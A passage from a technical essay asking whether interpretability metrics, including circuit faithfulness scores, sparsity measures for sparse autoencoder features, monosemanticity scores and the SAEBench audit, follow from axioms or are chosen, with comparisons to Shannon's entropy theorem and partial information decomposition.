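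Geng and colleagues also use resampling in their test of behaviour, whichever ablation they are testing. When they score circuits with zeros, they are therefore partly measuring how far zeros and resampling disagree. A behavioural test based on zeros might have made resampling look unreliable instead. The ten built-in mechanisms scored between 97% and 100% on the resampling test, which gives it some independent support. But the published circuit for one of the language-model tasks, completing Python documentation, scored only 34%. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers on this test without being the mechanism the model uses.

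They suspect that ablation distorts the score by giving the remaining components unusual inputs. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that reversed the ranking and did so again on new prompts. In 60 of these, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that the surrounding signals affect the ranking, but weaker evidence that they caused the mistakes, because the search tried up to 50 restorations for each pair. It would help to know how often the same search reverses correct rankings.

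### Deletion and insertion

Scores for input attributions involve similar choices. A deletion test removes the features with the highest attributions first and measures how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and adds those features back. Two scores for text work in much the same way. If p is the probability of the predicted class,

comprehensiveness = p(all words) − p(all except the top words), and

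sufficiency = p(all words) − p(only the top words).

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. The two scores can rank explanations differently even for a simple model. Suppose a review contains two interchangeable words of praise and a third useful word. The model's output is 0.6 if either word of praise is present, plus 0.3 if the third word is present. An explanation that picks one word of praise has a sufficiency of 0.3 and a comprehensiveness of 0, because the other word of praise keeps the output unchanged when the first is removed. An explanation that picks the third word has a sufficiency of 0.6 and a comprehensiveness of 0.3. The first explanation is therefore better on sufficiency and the second on comprehensiveness.

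In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) found a similar reversal on a one-line film review. Sufficiency ranked LIME last of four attribution methods and ranked first a method that omits one word at a time. A score based on how many words must be deleted to change the prediction put them in the opposite order. To choose among six scores, they checked how often each one rated the output of a real attribution method above random numbers. For BERT, a Google language model, comprehensiveness did so in 77% of cases and sufficiency in 74%. A score that only checks whether removing the top word changes the prediction did so in 8%, partly because it has just two possible values, which makes ties common. This test can identify a useless score, but it can't show which of two real methods is more faithful.

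The number of top words is also a choice. Chen, Subhash and colleagues note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that some tasks have a natural number and others don't. Chan and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words with equal weight. This gives small selections much more weight than the circuit benchmark does, although the two averages serve a similar purpose.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that we should expect faithfulness scores to disagree, because "faithful" doesn't fully specify what to measure. They break each score into the comparisons it makes, what counts as a good result in each, and how it combines the results. They also prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity (the average squared error when attributions predict the effect of random changes)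 can each reverse the others' rankings. In their view, the choices behind a score have to be justified by the setting. US lenders, for example, must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examine one bank's procedure for picking those reasons with a version of the Shapley value, and find that the legal setting supports some of the procedure's choices but not others.

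### Causal abstraction and actual causality

Causal abstraction comes closer to a derivation because it starts from a definition of a correct explanation. The researcher writes a simple causal model of how the network might solve a task and matches each variable in the model to some of the network's activations. If the explanation is correct, changing a variable should have the same effect as changing the matching activations.

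Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The hypothesis is that a language model carries the one, as people do on paper. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1. For 30 + 47, the carry is 0. The researcher runs the network on 17 + 25 but replaces the activations that supposedly hold the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the hypothesis is right, the network should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps for which the network and the causal model give the same answer.

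This settles several of the earlier decisions, because the hypothesis specifies the replacement value and an exact match between answers needs no normalization. Swaps can also distinguish circuits that ordinary faithfulness scores can't. In the network with two redundant nodes, setting A to 0 leaves the full network's output equal to X, but the circuit with only A always outputs 0. The circuit with only B fails when we set B to 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the full network every time.

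But real networks rarely meet this all-or-nothing requirement. To turn it into a score, researchers have to decide how often to test each kind of swap. Suppose the carry is the same in 80% of the pairs of sums. Activations that have no effect on the answer would then match the hypothesis 80% of the time, because nothing should change in those pairs. On Meta's Llama-3.1, one leading method reached at most 65% on the carry. We can't tell how well that supports the hypothesis without knowing how the researchers drew the pairs. Mueller and colleagues choose pairs that should change the answer, which keeps activations with no effect from scoring well but doesn't determine how often to test each kind of swap. Researchers also have to supply the causal model, and Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, cite work showing that one network can have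 several valid ones.

Actual causality, the philosophical study of what caused a particular event, includes cases where a backup would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle instead, so a simple removal test doesn't count Suzy's throw as a cause. The usual solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. Removing Suzy's throw then leaves the bottle intact, so her throw counts as a cause.

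*Slaying the Hydra* applies this to the GPT-2 circuit for names, which has backup heads that take over when someone ablates the primary ones. A simple removal test gives the backups an effect of 0.74 and the primary heads only 0.14. Holding other components fixed reverses the order, giving the backups 0.60 and the primary heads 1.16. This correction is principled, but the theory doesn't determine which components to hold fixed in a network. *Slaying the Hydra* averages over randomly chosen sets and lets the user choose the proportion of components to hold fixed. Holding every eligible component fixed made the circuits worse on two of three models. On the third, it made them more specific to the task but less faithful.

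### What would settle the choice

A search turned up no uniqueness theorem for a faithfulness score. The nearest result concerns stability, and a perfectly stable explanation can still be completely wrong about the model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) states four axioms for explanations that should stay much the same under small changes, and scores them by 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in the explanation. The axioms require the score to fall as Δ rises and to approach 1 as Δ approaches 0. The function e^(−Δ) also meets both requirements, so they don't single out the paper's formula.

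We can't derive a faithfulness score from Shapley's theorem, because the theorem takes a value function as given. Here that function would have to be the network's performance with each subset of components intact, which is what a faithfulness test measures.

A uniqueness theorem for faithfulness scores would need axioms about circuits. One candidate is that the score shouldn't change when the same network is redrawn with one component split into two. Another is that a circuit should score lower if it responds differently from the full network when a component is changed. Neither axiom determines how much each prompt or each change should count, so the user would probably have to supply those weights before the score could be proved unique.

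The purpose of a faithfulness score can settle some of the choices in its definition. An engineer who plans to delete components to remove a dangerous ability should ablate the circuit itself, in the same way as the planned deletion, and check for damage to other abilities. Someone who wants to know how the intact model reaches its answers has more reason to swap activations between real prompts.

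Researchers could then compare the scores for a stated purpose. They would adapt the design of Geng and colleagues, with several circuits of equal size for each task, and use each faithfulness score to select one. They would also choose in advance a set of changes to the full model that didn't favour any of the competing types of ablation. For the engineer, these might be permanent edits to the model's weights. The best score would be the one whose selected circuits most accurately predicted the effects of those changes. If the same score did best for several purposes, researchers would have a good reason to adopt it as a standard even without a theorem. If the best score depended on the purpose, a benchmark would need a separate ranking for each one.

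## Are measures of feature quality derived or chosen?

Researchers often build circuits from the features that a sparse autoencoder learns, because a network's own components can be hard to interpret. Such a circuit is only as clear as its features, so researchers need to measure feature quality. One part of feature quality, sparsity, has axioms, though most of them come from the study of wealth.

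### Six criteria for sparsity

A code is the list of activations that an autoencoder produces for one input. A code is sparse if a few activations make up most of its total. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) lists six criteria that a measure of sparsity should meet. Hurley and Rickard took the first four from the economist Hugh Dalton, who wanted to measure how unequally people share wealth, so a sparse code corresponds to a society in which a few people own almost everything. The last two columns of the table show how each change affects two measures.

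| Criterion | Change to the code | Sparsity must | Gini index | Active features (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Move part of a larger activation to a smaller one: (0, 1, 3, 5) becomes (0, 2, 3, 4) | Fall | 0.47 to 0.36 | 3 to 3 |
| Scaling | Multiply everything by the same number: (0, 1, 3, 5) becomes (0, 2, 6, 10) | Stay the same | 0.47 to 0.47 | 3 to 3 |
| Rising Tide | Add the same amount to everything: (1, 3, 5) becomes (1.5, 3.5, 5.5) | Fall | 0.30 to 0.25 | 3 to 3 |
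| Cloning | Append a copy of the code (0, 1, 3, 5) | Stay the same | 0.47 to 0.47 | 3 to 6 |
| Bill Gates | Make one activation very large: (0, 1, 3, 5) becomes (0, 1, 3, 20) | Rise | 0.47 to 0.65 | 3 to 3 |
| Babies | Append zeros: (0, 1, 3, 5) becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 3, 5) | Rise | 0.47 to 0.65 | 3 to 3 |

Each criterion also has an exact form. For a measure S and a code c, for instance, Robin Hood requires S(…, cᵢ − α, …, cⱼ + α, …) < S(c) whenever cᵢ > cⱼ and 0 < α < (cᵢ − cⱼ)/2.

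L0, the number of active features, is the standard measure for sparse autoencoders, and a lower L0 means a sparser code. It meets only the Scaling criterion. Hurley and Rickard say it also meets Babies, but they count the zeros in a code instead of the nonzero entries, and appending a zero changes only the number of zeros. The sum of the activations, which the basic autoencoder uses as its sparsity penalty in training, meets only Rising Tide.

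The Gini index is

S(c) = 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ / Σc) × (N − k + ½)/N,

where the N activations run from smallest to largest. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures, and it was the only one to meet all six criteria. That is a process of elimination and not a uniqueness theorem, because a sixteenth measure might pass too.

It is easy to make a measure that meets all six criteria by correcting another of the fifteen. The ratio √(Σc²)/Σc fails Cloning and Babies because it does not account for the length of the code. Multiplying it by √N, where N is that length, fixes both failures. The code (0, 1, 3, 5) then scores 1.31, and so does the code followed by a copy of itself. The corrected ratio also meets the other four criteria. It ranks codes in the same order as one member of a family of measures called pq-means, and the journal version of the comparison added this family in 2009. Anonymous reviewers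 had suggested the family, according to *Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015).

Measures that meet all six criteria can still disagree about which of two codes is sparser. The Gini index is higher for (4, 4, 0, 0) than for (5.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8), at 0.50 and 0.45, so it ranks the first code as sparser. The corrected ratio reverses that ranking, with values of 1.41 and 1.44.

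The list of criteria is also longer than necessary. Hurley and Rickard prove that Bill Gates follows from Robin Hood and Scaling, and that Babies follows from those two and Cloning. Rising Tide also follows from Robin Hood and Scaling. If we add a constant to every activation and then scale the code back to its old total, every activation moves part of the way towards the average, which a series of Robin Hood transfers could also achieve. Hurley and Rickard missed this, and list the uncorrected ratio as meeting Robin Hood and Scaling but failing Rising Tide, when it meets all three. In the table's example, adding a constant lowers the ratio from 0.66 to 0.64.

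So only Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning narrow the choice of measure, and they still leave a lot of freedom. Pastor and colleagues add symmetry and continuity to these three and get a formula whose two parameters, p and q, the user still has to choose. They also report that the Gini index fails Cloning, but this is because their version is N/(N + 1) times the usual one. With that version, (4, 4, 0, 0) scores 0.40 and the doubled code scores 0.44.

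### Do the criteria suit learned features?

The code (4, 4, 0, 0) is sparser than (7.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0) by L0, with two active features against three, but less sparse by the Gini index, 0.50 against 0.71. If the two small activations are noise, a researcher can ignore them and explain the input with one feature, so the Gini index is more useful. L0 is more useful if the small activations affect what the network does next, because the researcher then has three features to understand. Hurley and Rickard consider L0 unsuitable for noisy data because it counts a tiny activation as much as a large one. A researcher can count only the activations above some threshold, but the result then depends heavily on the threshold.

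Cloning and Babies are harder to defend for learned features. Two autoencoders might produce the same 50 nonzero activations for an input, one from a dictionary of 4,000 features and the other from a dictionary of 65,000. Babies requires the code from the larger dictionary to score as sparser, although a researcher has 50 features to read either way. Cloning requires the score to stay the same when a code is duplicated, even though the researcher then has twice as many active features to read. Hurley and Rickard themselves call Cloning arguable for some applications.

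Whether one accepts Cloning can change the conclusion of a real study. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons (individual hidden units) a language model has to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Someone who accepts Cloning would compare the shares and conclude that the larger model is sparser, while someone who has to inspect the neurons would compare the numbers and conclude that it is less sparse.

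For autoencoders, a sparsity score should arguably also stay the same when a feature is rescaled, a requirement that has no counterpart in economics. An autoencoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results, so making one feature's activations ten times larger and its direction ten times shorter leaves every reconstruction unchanged. This rescaling doesn't affect L0, but it can change the Gini index. For example, rescaling the first feature of (4, 4, 0, 0) gives (40, 4, 0, 0), which raises the Gini index from 0.50 to 0.70.

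This requirement comes close to singling out L0. Since we can rescale every nonzero activation to 1, the score can depend only on which features are active. If the order of the features doesn't matter, it can depend only on how many are active and how many there are in total. If adding a feature that never fires also changes nothing, the score depends only on the number of active features. Any measure that meets these conditions, and falls as more features become active, must rank codes exactly as L0 does.

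This is a small uniqueness theorem, and a critic can reject its premises. The condition about features that never fire contradicts Babies. The rescaling requirement is also much less compelling if every direction has the same length, as in the basic design described in *SAEBench*, because the activations are then in comparable units.

Even if L0 is the right measure of sparsity, a sparser code isn't always better. SAEBench mentions an autoencoder with unlimited features, which could in theory reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time and teach us nothing about the network. Sparsity also encourages a fault called feature absorption. A picture of a pig should activate both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature. An autoencoder can lower L0 by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, so that only one fires. The "mammal" feature then has an exception that its name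 doesn't suggest.

### Description length

Description length starts from a task, which is to send a network's activations to someone else in as few bits as possible. The sender and the receiver share the dictionary of features. For each input, the sender names the active features, gives their activations, and then sends whatever correction the receiver needs to reach an agreed accuracy. With k active features out of n, and b bits for each activation, the message takes

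log₂ C(n, k) + k × b bits,

plus the correction, where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k features from n.

This improves on L0 in two ways. Naming a feature takes more bits when there are more features to choose from, so the formula penalizes larger dictionaries. It also measures reconstruction error in bits, like its other terms, so the task determines how much error to accept for a given gain in sparsity. Researchers who train an autoencoder in the usual way have to choose that tradeoff themselves.

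The sender still has to choose how many bits to use for each activation, and that choice can change which autoencoder is better. Suppose two autoencoders are equally accurate, but one has 50 active features out of 4,096 and the other has 40 out of 65,536. Naming the active features takes 385 bits for the first and 481 for the second. At 8 bits per activation, the totals are 785 and 801, so the first is better despite its higher L0. At 16 bits per activation, the totals are 1,185 and 1,121, so the second is better. The agreed accuracy limits how coarsely the sender can round the activations, but someone has to choose that accuracy.

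We also have to decide whether to count the dictionary as part of the message. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each of a million activation vectors needs only 20 bits to identify each one. But if each feature's direction is stored as 2,000 numbers at 8 bits each, the dictionary adds 16,000 bits per vector. SAEBench's useless autoencoder would therefore get an excellent score from a measure that leaves out the dictionary.

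How many bits feature absorption saves also depends on the sender's code. It saves bits under the formula above because the formula treats every set of k features as equally likely. A code that used the fact that every pig is a mammal would need no extra bits for "mammal" after naming "pig", which would remove most of the saving from absorption.

Description length is fixed once the user supplies the accuracy, the code and a rule about the dictionary. But it is derived from the goal of sending activations in few bits, and a short message can still be impossible for a person to understand.

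### Scores for a single meaning

Some scores try to measure directly whether a feature has a single meaning. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed the MonoSemanticity score for features that respond to images. It asks how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another:

MS = Σ rₙₘ sₙₘ / Σ rₙₘ, summed over all pairs of different images n and m.

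Here sₙₘ is the similarity of the two images according to a separate image encoder, a network that turns images into vectors. The weight rₙₘ is the product of the feature's activations on the two images, with activations rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The published formula divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A feature that fires on few images would then score close to 0 whatever those images showed, yet the best features in the paper score 1.00.

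For example, a feature might activate at 1 on each of two parrot images and at 0.5 on a ruler image. If the encoder gives the parrots a similarity of 0.9 and each parrot a similarity of 0.1 to the ruler, the score is (0.9 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.50. A second encoder might rate all the images as more alike, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.55. The same feature would then score 0.75.

Real encoders differ by at least this much. Filus and Pokuciński found that the average similarity between images was 0.07 for the encoder DINOv3, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.52 for CLIP. A feature that fired on images at random would therefore score about 0.07 if the researcher picked DINOv3 and about 0.52 if they picked CLIP.

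Pach and colleagues checked their score against human judgment. They showed people the 16 images that most activated each of two features and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority answer matched the score on 79.0% of 1,000 such questions. Agreement was 93.5% when the two features' scores differed by 0.8 to 0.9, but only 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1, close to the 50% expected by chance. The score is therefore good at separating clear features from very unclear ones, but researchers who compare two good autoencoders usually need to detect small differences.

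Filus and Pokuciński's alternative, the Tversky score, needs no separate encoder. It describes each image by the set of autoencoder features that are active on it, and compares two images with sets A and B by

|A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + α|A \ B| + β|B \ A|).

A feature's score is the average of this similarity over pairs of images that activate it. If one image activates "wings", "beak" and "feathers" and another activates "wings", "beak" and "sky", they share two features and each has one of its own. With both weights set to 1, as in the paper, the similarity is 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 0.5.

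The formula comes from Amos Tversky's work on how people judge similarity, but it does not fix the weights, and changing them can change which feature scores higher. Suppose that, with weights of 1, one feature has two pairs of images with similarities of 1 and 0.2, and another has two pairs at 0.57 each. The first feature has the higher average, 0.60 against 0.57. If the weights are changed to ½, the averages become 0.67 and 0.73, and the second feature scores higher.

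The score also requires choosing a threshold above which a feature counts as active. Filus and Pokuciński use the feature's average activation in training. A feature's score also depends on the rest of the dictionary. If the autoencoder had learned two "beak" features that always fire together, the two bird images would share three features out of five, and their similarity would rise to 0.6, even though the meaning of "wings" would not have changed.

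The two scores agree well in some settings. For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, the rank correlation between them was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 configurations, while for CLIP it ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. Filus and Pokuciński also removed the features most relevant to a class of images and measured how far a classifier's accuracy on that class fell. Which score better predicted the fall depended on the network. With four features removed, the correlation between an autoencoder's average score and the fall in accuracy on CLIP was 0.86 for the Tversky score and 0.65 for the MonoSemanticity score. On BLIP2, it was 0.62 for Tversky and 0.75 for MonoSemanticity.

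A deeper problem is that both scores reward features for firing on similar images. A feature that fires on anything red has one obvious meaning, but it would probably score low on both because the images may show apples, fire engines and sunsets. A feature that responds to both dogs and leashes could score well because the two often appear together. Filus and Pokuciński acknowledge that their score suits natural images, where related things tend to occur together. Neither paper offers an axiom for single meanings, which would have to define when two things count as the same.

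### SAEBench and its audit

The designers of *SAEBench* knew of no single ideal metric, so they combined eight. One measures how well a network still predicts text after the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its real activations. If H is the network's loss, the score is

(H with the reconstruction − H with zeros) / (H originally − H with zeros).

This has the same form as a normalized faithfulness score, and its scale likewise depends on the choice of zero point. If the loss is 3 originally, 3.45 after reconstruction and 12 with the activations set to zero, the score is 0.95. If the zero point is instead the loss with an average activation, and that loss is 6, the same reconstruction scores 0.85.

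The other seven metrics test features more directly. Automated interpretability has a language model describe a feature and then predict where it will fire. RAVEL tests whether changing features can make a network place Paris in Japan while still believing that people there speak French. Absorption and the removal of dangerous knowledge each have a test. The remaining three are:

- Sparse probing trains a simple classifier to detect a concept, such as a profession, from only a few features.
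- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender, and measures how much removing a few features corrects it.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the features most relevant to one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work.

At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP). A count like this depends on which metrics the suite includes and whether each one works.

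*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit by one of SAEBench's own developers, examined six of the suite's evaluations. It could test only sparse probing, TPP and SCR against known features, because the other three need real language. The audit built artificial activations from 16,384 known directions and trained 35 autoencoders on those activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, with 4,096 features in each autoencoder. It then measured each autoencoder's true quality by how closely its learned directions matched the real ones and by how accurately its features fired when the real ones did. The table shows each evaluation's rank correlation with both measures, for tasks about features that the autoencoders should have learned.

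| Evaluation | Features used or removed | Matching directions | Firing at the right times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

With ten features removed, the audit's perfect autoencoder, built from the real features, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones, even though SCR looks acceptable at that setting. In variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with matching directions ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. When 50 or more features were removed, TPP also got worse as training went on for every autoencoder in the audit. The audit recommends using neither metric. Two of the five results in favour of the Matryoshka design are therefore weak evidence, but the other three are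 unaffected.

Sparse probing did better, but its scores can be close to the maximum even when the learned features are imperfect. With 16 features, nearly every autoencoder detected single features with more than 99% accuracy, although the match between their directions and the real ones was only 0.56 to 0.79. The most reliable evaluation was an expanded version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. When the audit repeated it on the same autoencoder with different random seeds, two scores had to differ by at least 0.008 for the difference to be meaningful. For TPP with 50 features removed, they had to differ by at least 0.083, which is almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

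Small improvements are hard to detect even with the better metrics. The audit compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, each trained three times, on 34 metrics. Only seven metrics reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction.

Knowing the real features doesn't produce a single measure of quality either. The audit's two kinds of true quality often peak at different levels of sparsity, and TPP with 500 features removed correlates positively with one and negatively with the other. The audit counts an evaluation as successful if it follows either. Accurate directions are more useful for steering a network by adding a feature's direction, while detecting a dangerous topic requires the feature to fire at the right times.

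### How many jobs does a neuron have?

In late 2026, several researchers argued that a network's own neurons are clear enough to study without an autoencoder. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata considers each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

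The estimate depends on what counts as one job. One neuron responds to the Titanic, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Another first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that letter pair. Cammarata treats such cases as natural growth from a single idea, but a stricter judge could count several jobs. Cammarata admits that the figure varies with this judgment and with how many weak activations one includes, and that the essay gives a number mainly because early reviewers wanted one.

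A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces some of this judgment with a procedure. It finds the small circuits that a neuron takes part in, groups similar ones together, and sorts neurons by whether they have one group, mostly one, or several. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarizes each group as a context in which the neuron fires, paired with a reason for firing, and says most neurons have only one. This procedure is more repeatable than reading examples, but any such grouping needs a rule for how similar two circuits must be, and a stricter rule produces more groups per neuron.

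In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) judge neurons by what they contribute to the output instead of only by what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated jobs if judged by its inputs but only one if judged by its output, because it makes the word "John" more likely in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

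That result doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because the two figures measure different things. Neither comes from axioms, and both depend on a judgment about which concepts are related. But the choice between measuring inputs and measuring outputs follows from a purpose. The "John" neuron would make a poor detector of password cracking, because it would also fire on the Gospels, but researchers could still use it to make a model say "John".

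Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons for steering models and for detecting harmful text. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors, they generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. We would expect this pattern if neurons are clearer in their outputs than in their inputs, though the classifiers also had the advantage of labels.

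## Did axioms settle how to measure information?

Few measures of feature quality have a uniqueness theorem, and researchers disagree about how to test them. In information theory, the mathematical study of communication, nearly everyone accepts entropy as a measure of how uncertain we are about an outcome before we see it. Claude Shannon proved a uniqueness theorem for it in 1948. Specialists have argued since 2010 about how to separate the information that several sources share from the information that only one of them has. They have proposed about twenty axioms but still don't agree on a measure.

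### Shannon's theorem

Shannon looked for a measure H(p₁, …, pₙ) of the uncertainty about an outcome with n possibilities, where pᵢ is the probability of possibility i. He required three things:

- Continuity: a tiny change in the probabilities never makes H jump.
- Monotonicity: when all the possibilities are equally likely, H rises with their number.
- Grouping: if we break a choice into two successive choices, H for the whole is the weighted sum of H for the parts.

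Grouping is the least obvious of these. Suppose three possibilities have probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. We could pick one directly, or we could first toss a coin to decide between the first possibility and the other two, and then choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The results have the same probabilities either way, so Shannon required

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3).

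The factor of ½ is there because we have to make the second choice only half of the time.

Shannon proved that the only measures with all three properties have the form

H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. In the example, H(1/2, 1/2) is 1 bit and H(2/3, 1/3) is 0.918 bits, so both sides equal 1.459.

The proof begins with equally likely possibilities. Let A(n) be the value of H when there are n of them.

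1. Choosing among 8 possibilities is the same as making three successive choices between 2, so grouping gives A(8) = 3A(2). In general, A(sᵐ) = m·A(s).
2. The number 3⁷ = 2,187 lies between 2¹¹ = 2,048 and 2¹² = 4,096. Since A rises with n, 7A(3) must lie between 11A(2) and 12A(2), which puts A(3)/A(2) between 1.57 and 1.71. Higher powers of 3 narrow this range around log₂ 3, or 1.585. The same argument works for any two numbers, so A(n) = K log n.
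3. To get unequal probabilities, we can sort equally likely possibilities into groups. Six possibilities in groups of 3, 2 and 1 give group probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. By grouping, A(6) = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½A(3) + ⅓A(2). In bits, this is 2.585 = H + 0.792 + 0.333, so H is again 1.459. The method covers all fractions, and continuity extends it to every other probability.

### Shannon's reason for using entropy

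Shannon wrote that the theorem was "in no way necessary for the present theory". He included it mainly to make the definition plausible, and said that the definition's real justification would come from its implications.

Most importantly, H determines how short an encoded message can be. Suppose a source sends 1,000 symbols, each of them A, B or C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The message will nearly always contain about 500 As, 333 Bs and 167 Cs. Each such message has a probability of roughly 2⁻¹⁴⁵⁹, so there are roughly 2¹⁴⁵⁹ of them, and we can number them all using about 1,459 bits, or H ≈ 1.459 bits per symbol. Under Shannon's coding theorem, codes for long messages can get as close as we like to H bits per symbol, but no code can reliably use fewer. Dividing a channel's capacity in bits per second by H therefore gives the limit on how many symbols it can carry per second.

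Real codes come close to this limit. Writing A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11 takes an average of 1.5 bits per symbol, and coding longer blocks of symbols brings the average down towards 1.459.

The coding theorem's limit on how far messages can be compressed holds whether or not anyone accepts the grouping axiom. The theorem also helps explain why the axiom seems right, since a message can first identify a group and then, if necessary, a member of it, and the lengths of the two parts add up.

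### Rényi's family of entropies

Uniqueness depends heavily on grouping. In 1961, Rényi considered replacing it with a much weaker requirement, that the entropy of two independent experiments together should be the sum of their separate entropies. Infinitely many measures then qualify, including

H_α = log₂(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

for every positive α except 1. As α approaches 1, H_α approaches Shannon's entropy.

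For the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the entropy of order 2 is 1.363 bits. If we split the choice into two steps as before, the weighted sum is 1.424 bits, so this measure violates grouping. Without grouping, the remaining axioms give no reason to prefer 1.459 to 1.363. The coding theorem settles the choice for compression, because it puts the limit for 1,000 symbols at about 1,459 bits, and any attempt to compress them into 1,363 bits would fail.

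Other members of the family suit other tasks. Suppose half of all users choose the password 123456, and the rest choose at random from 2²⁰ others, about a million. An attacker's first guess then succeeds half of the time, although Shannon's entropy, by grouping, is 1 + ½ × 20 = 11 bits, which would suggest that passwords are fairly hard to guess. As α grows without limit, Rényi's entropy approaches −log₂ of the largest probability, which is 1 bit here. This limit is more useful than Shannon's entropy for finding how often a single guess will succeed.

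Many generalizations have no such use. *Measuring information beyond communication theory* (Aczél, 1984) surveyed the field to ask why some generalized measures may be useful and others not. Evidently, a measure could satisfy a list of axioms without being useful.

### The dispute over Shore and Johnson's axioms

Entropy is also used in statistics to choose a probability distribution when the data don't determine one. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the data. In 1980, John Shore and Rodney Johnson tried to derive this principle from axioms about consistent reasoning. They required, for example, that the answer be unique, not depend on the choice of coordinates, and be the same whether we treat independent systems separately or together. They concluded that we must maximize Shannon's entropy, or a function that ranks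 distributions in the same order.

Jos Uffink argued in 1995 that the axioms also allow us to maximize Rényi's entropies. But Steve Pressé and colleagues argued in 2013 that alternatives to Shannon's entropy introduce biases that the data don't support. Petr Jizba and Jan Korbel defended Uffink's conclusion in 2019.

Much of the disagreement is about what the axiom on independent systems means. Suppose we know that each of two coins lands heads with probability 0.7, but know nothing about any link between them. If we maximize Shannon's entropy, the probability of two heads is 0.49, as it would be for independent coins. If we maximize the entropy of order 2, it is 0.45, so the coins are no longer independent.

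A strong reading of the axiom requires us to treat systems as independent unless the data connect them, which rules out Rényi's entropy of order 2. A weaker reading requires only that separate and joint analyses agree when we already know the systems are independent. Order 2 meets this requirement, because Rényi's entropies add up for independent systems. The strong reading seems sensible for most statistical work, but it assumes more, and the weaker reading doesn't single out Shannon's entropy.

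### Splitting information among several sources

Mutual information, written I(S; T), is the average amount by which learning a source S reduces the entropy of a target T. With two sources, which might be features of a model whose prediction is the target, researchers often want to know how much of the information is redundant and how much is synergistic. Mutual information doesn't separate the two. Information is redundant when either source alone provides it, as when both are copies of the target. It is synergistic when only the two sources together provide it. For example, if the sources are two independent fair coin tosses and the target records whether they differ (the XOR function), neither toss is informative alone, but together they determine the target.

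Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer introduced in 2010, divides the total into redundancy R, information unique to each source, U₁ and U₂, and synergy Y:

I(S₁; T) = R + U₁

I(S₂; T) = R + U₂

I(S₁, S₂; T) = R + U₁ + U₂ + Y

We can calculate the left-hand sides from the probabilities, but that gives three equations for four unknowns. A definition of redundancy would determine the rest. Williams and Beer proposed three axioms for it:

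- Symmetry: the order of the sources doesn't matter.
- Self-redundancy: the redundancy of a single source is its mutual information with the target.
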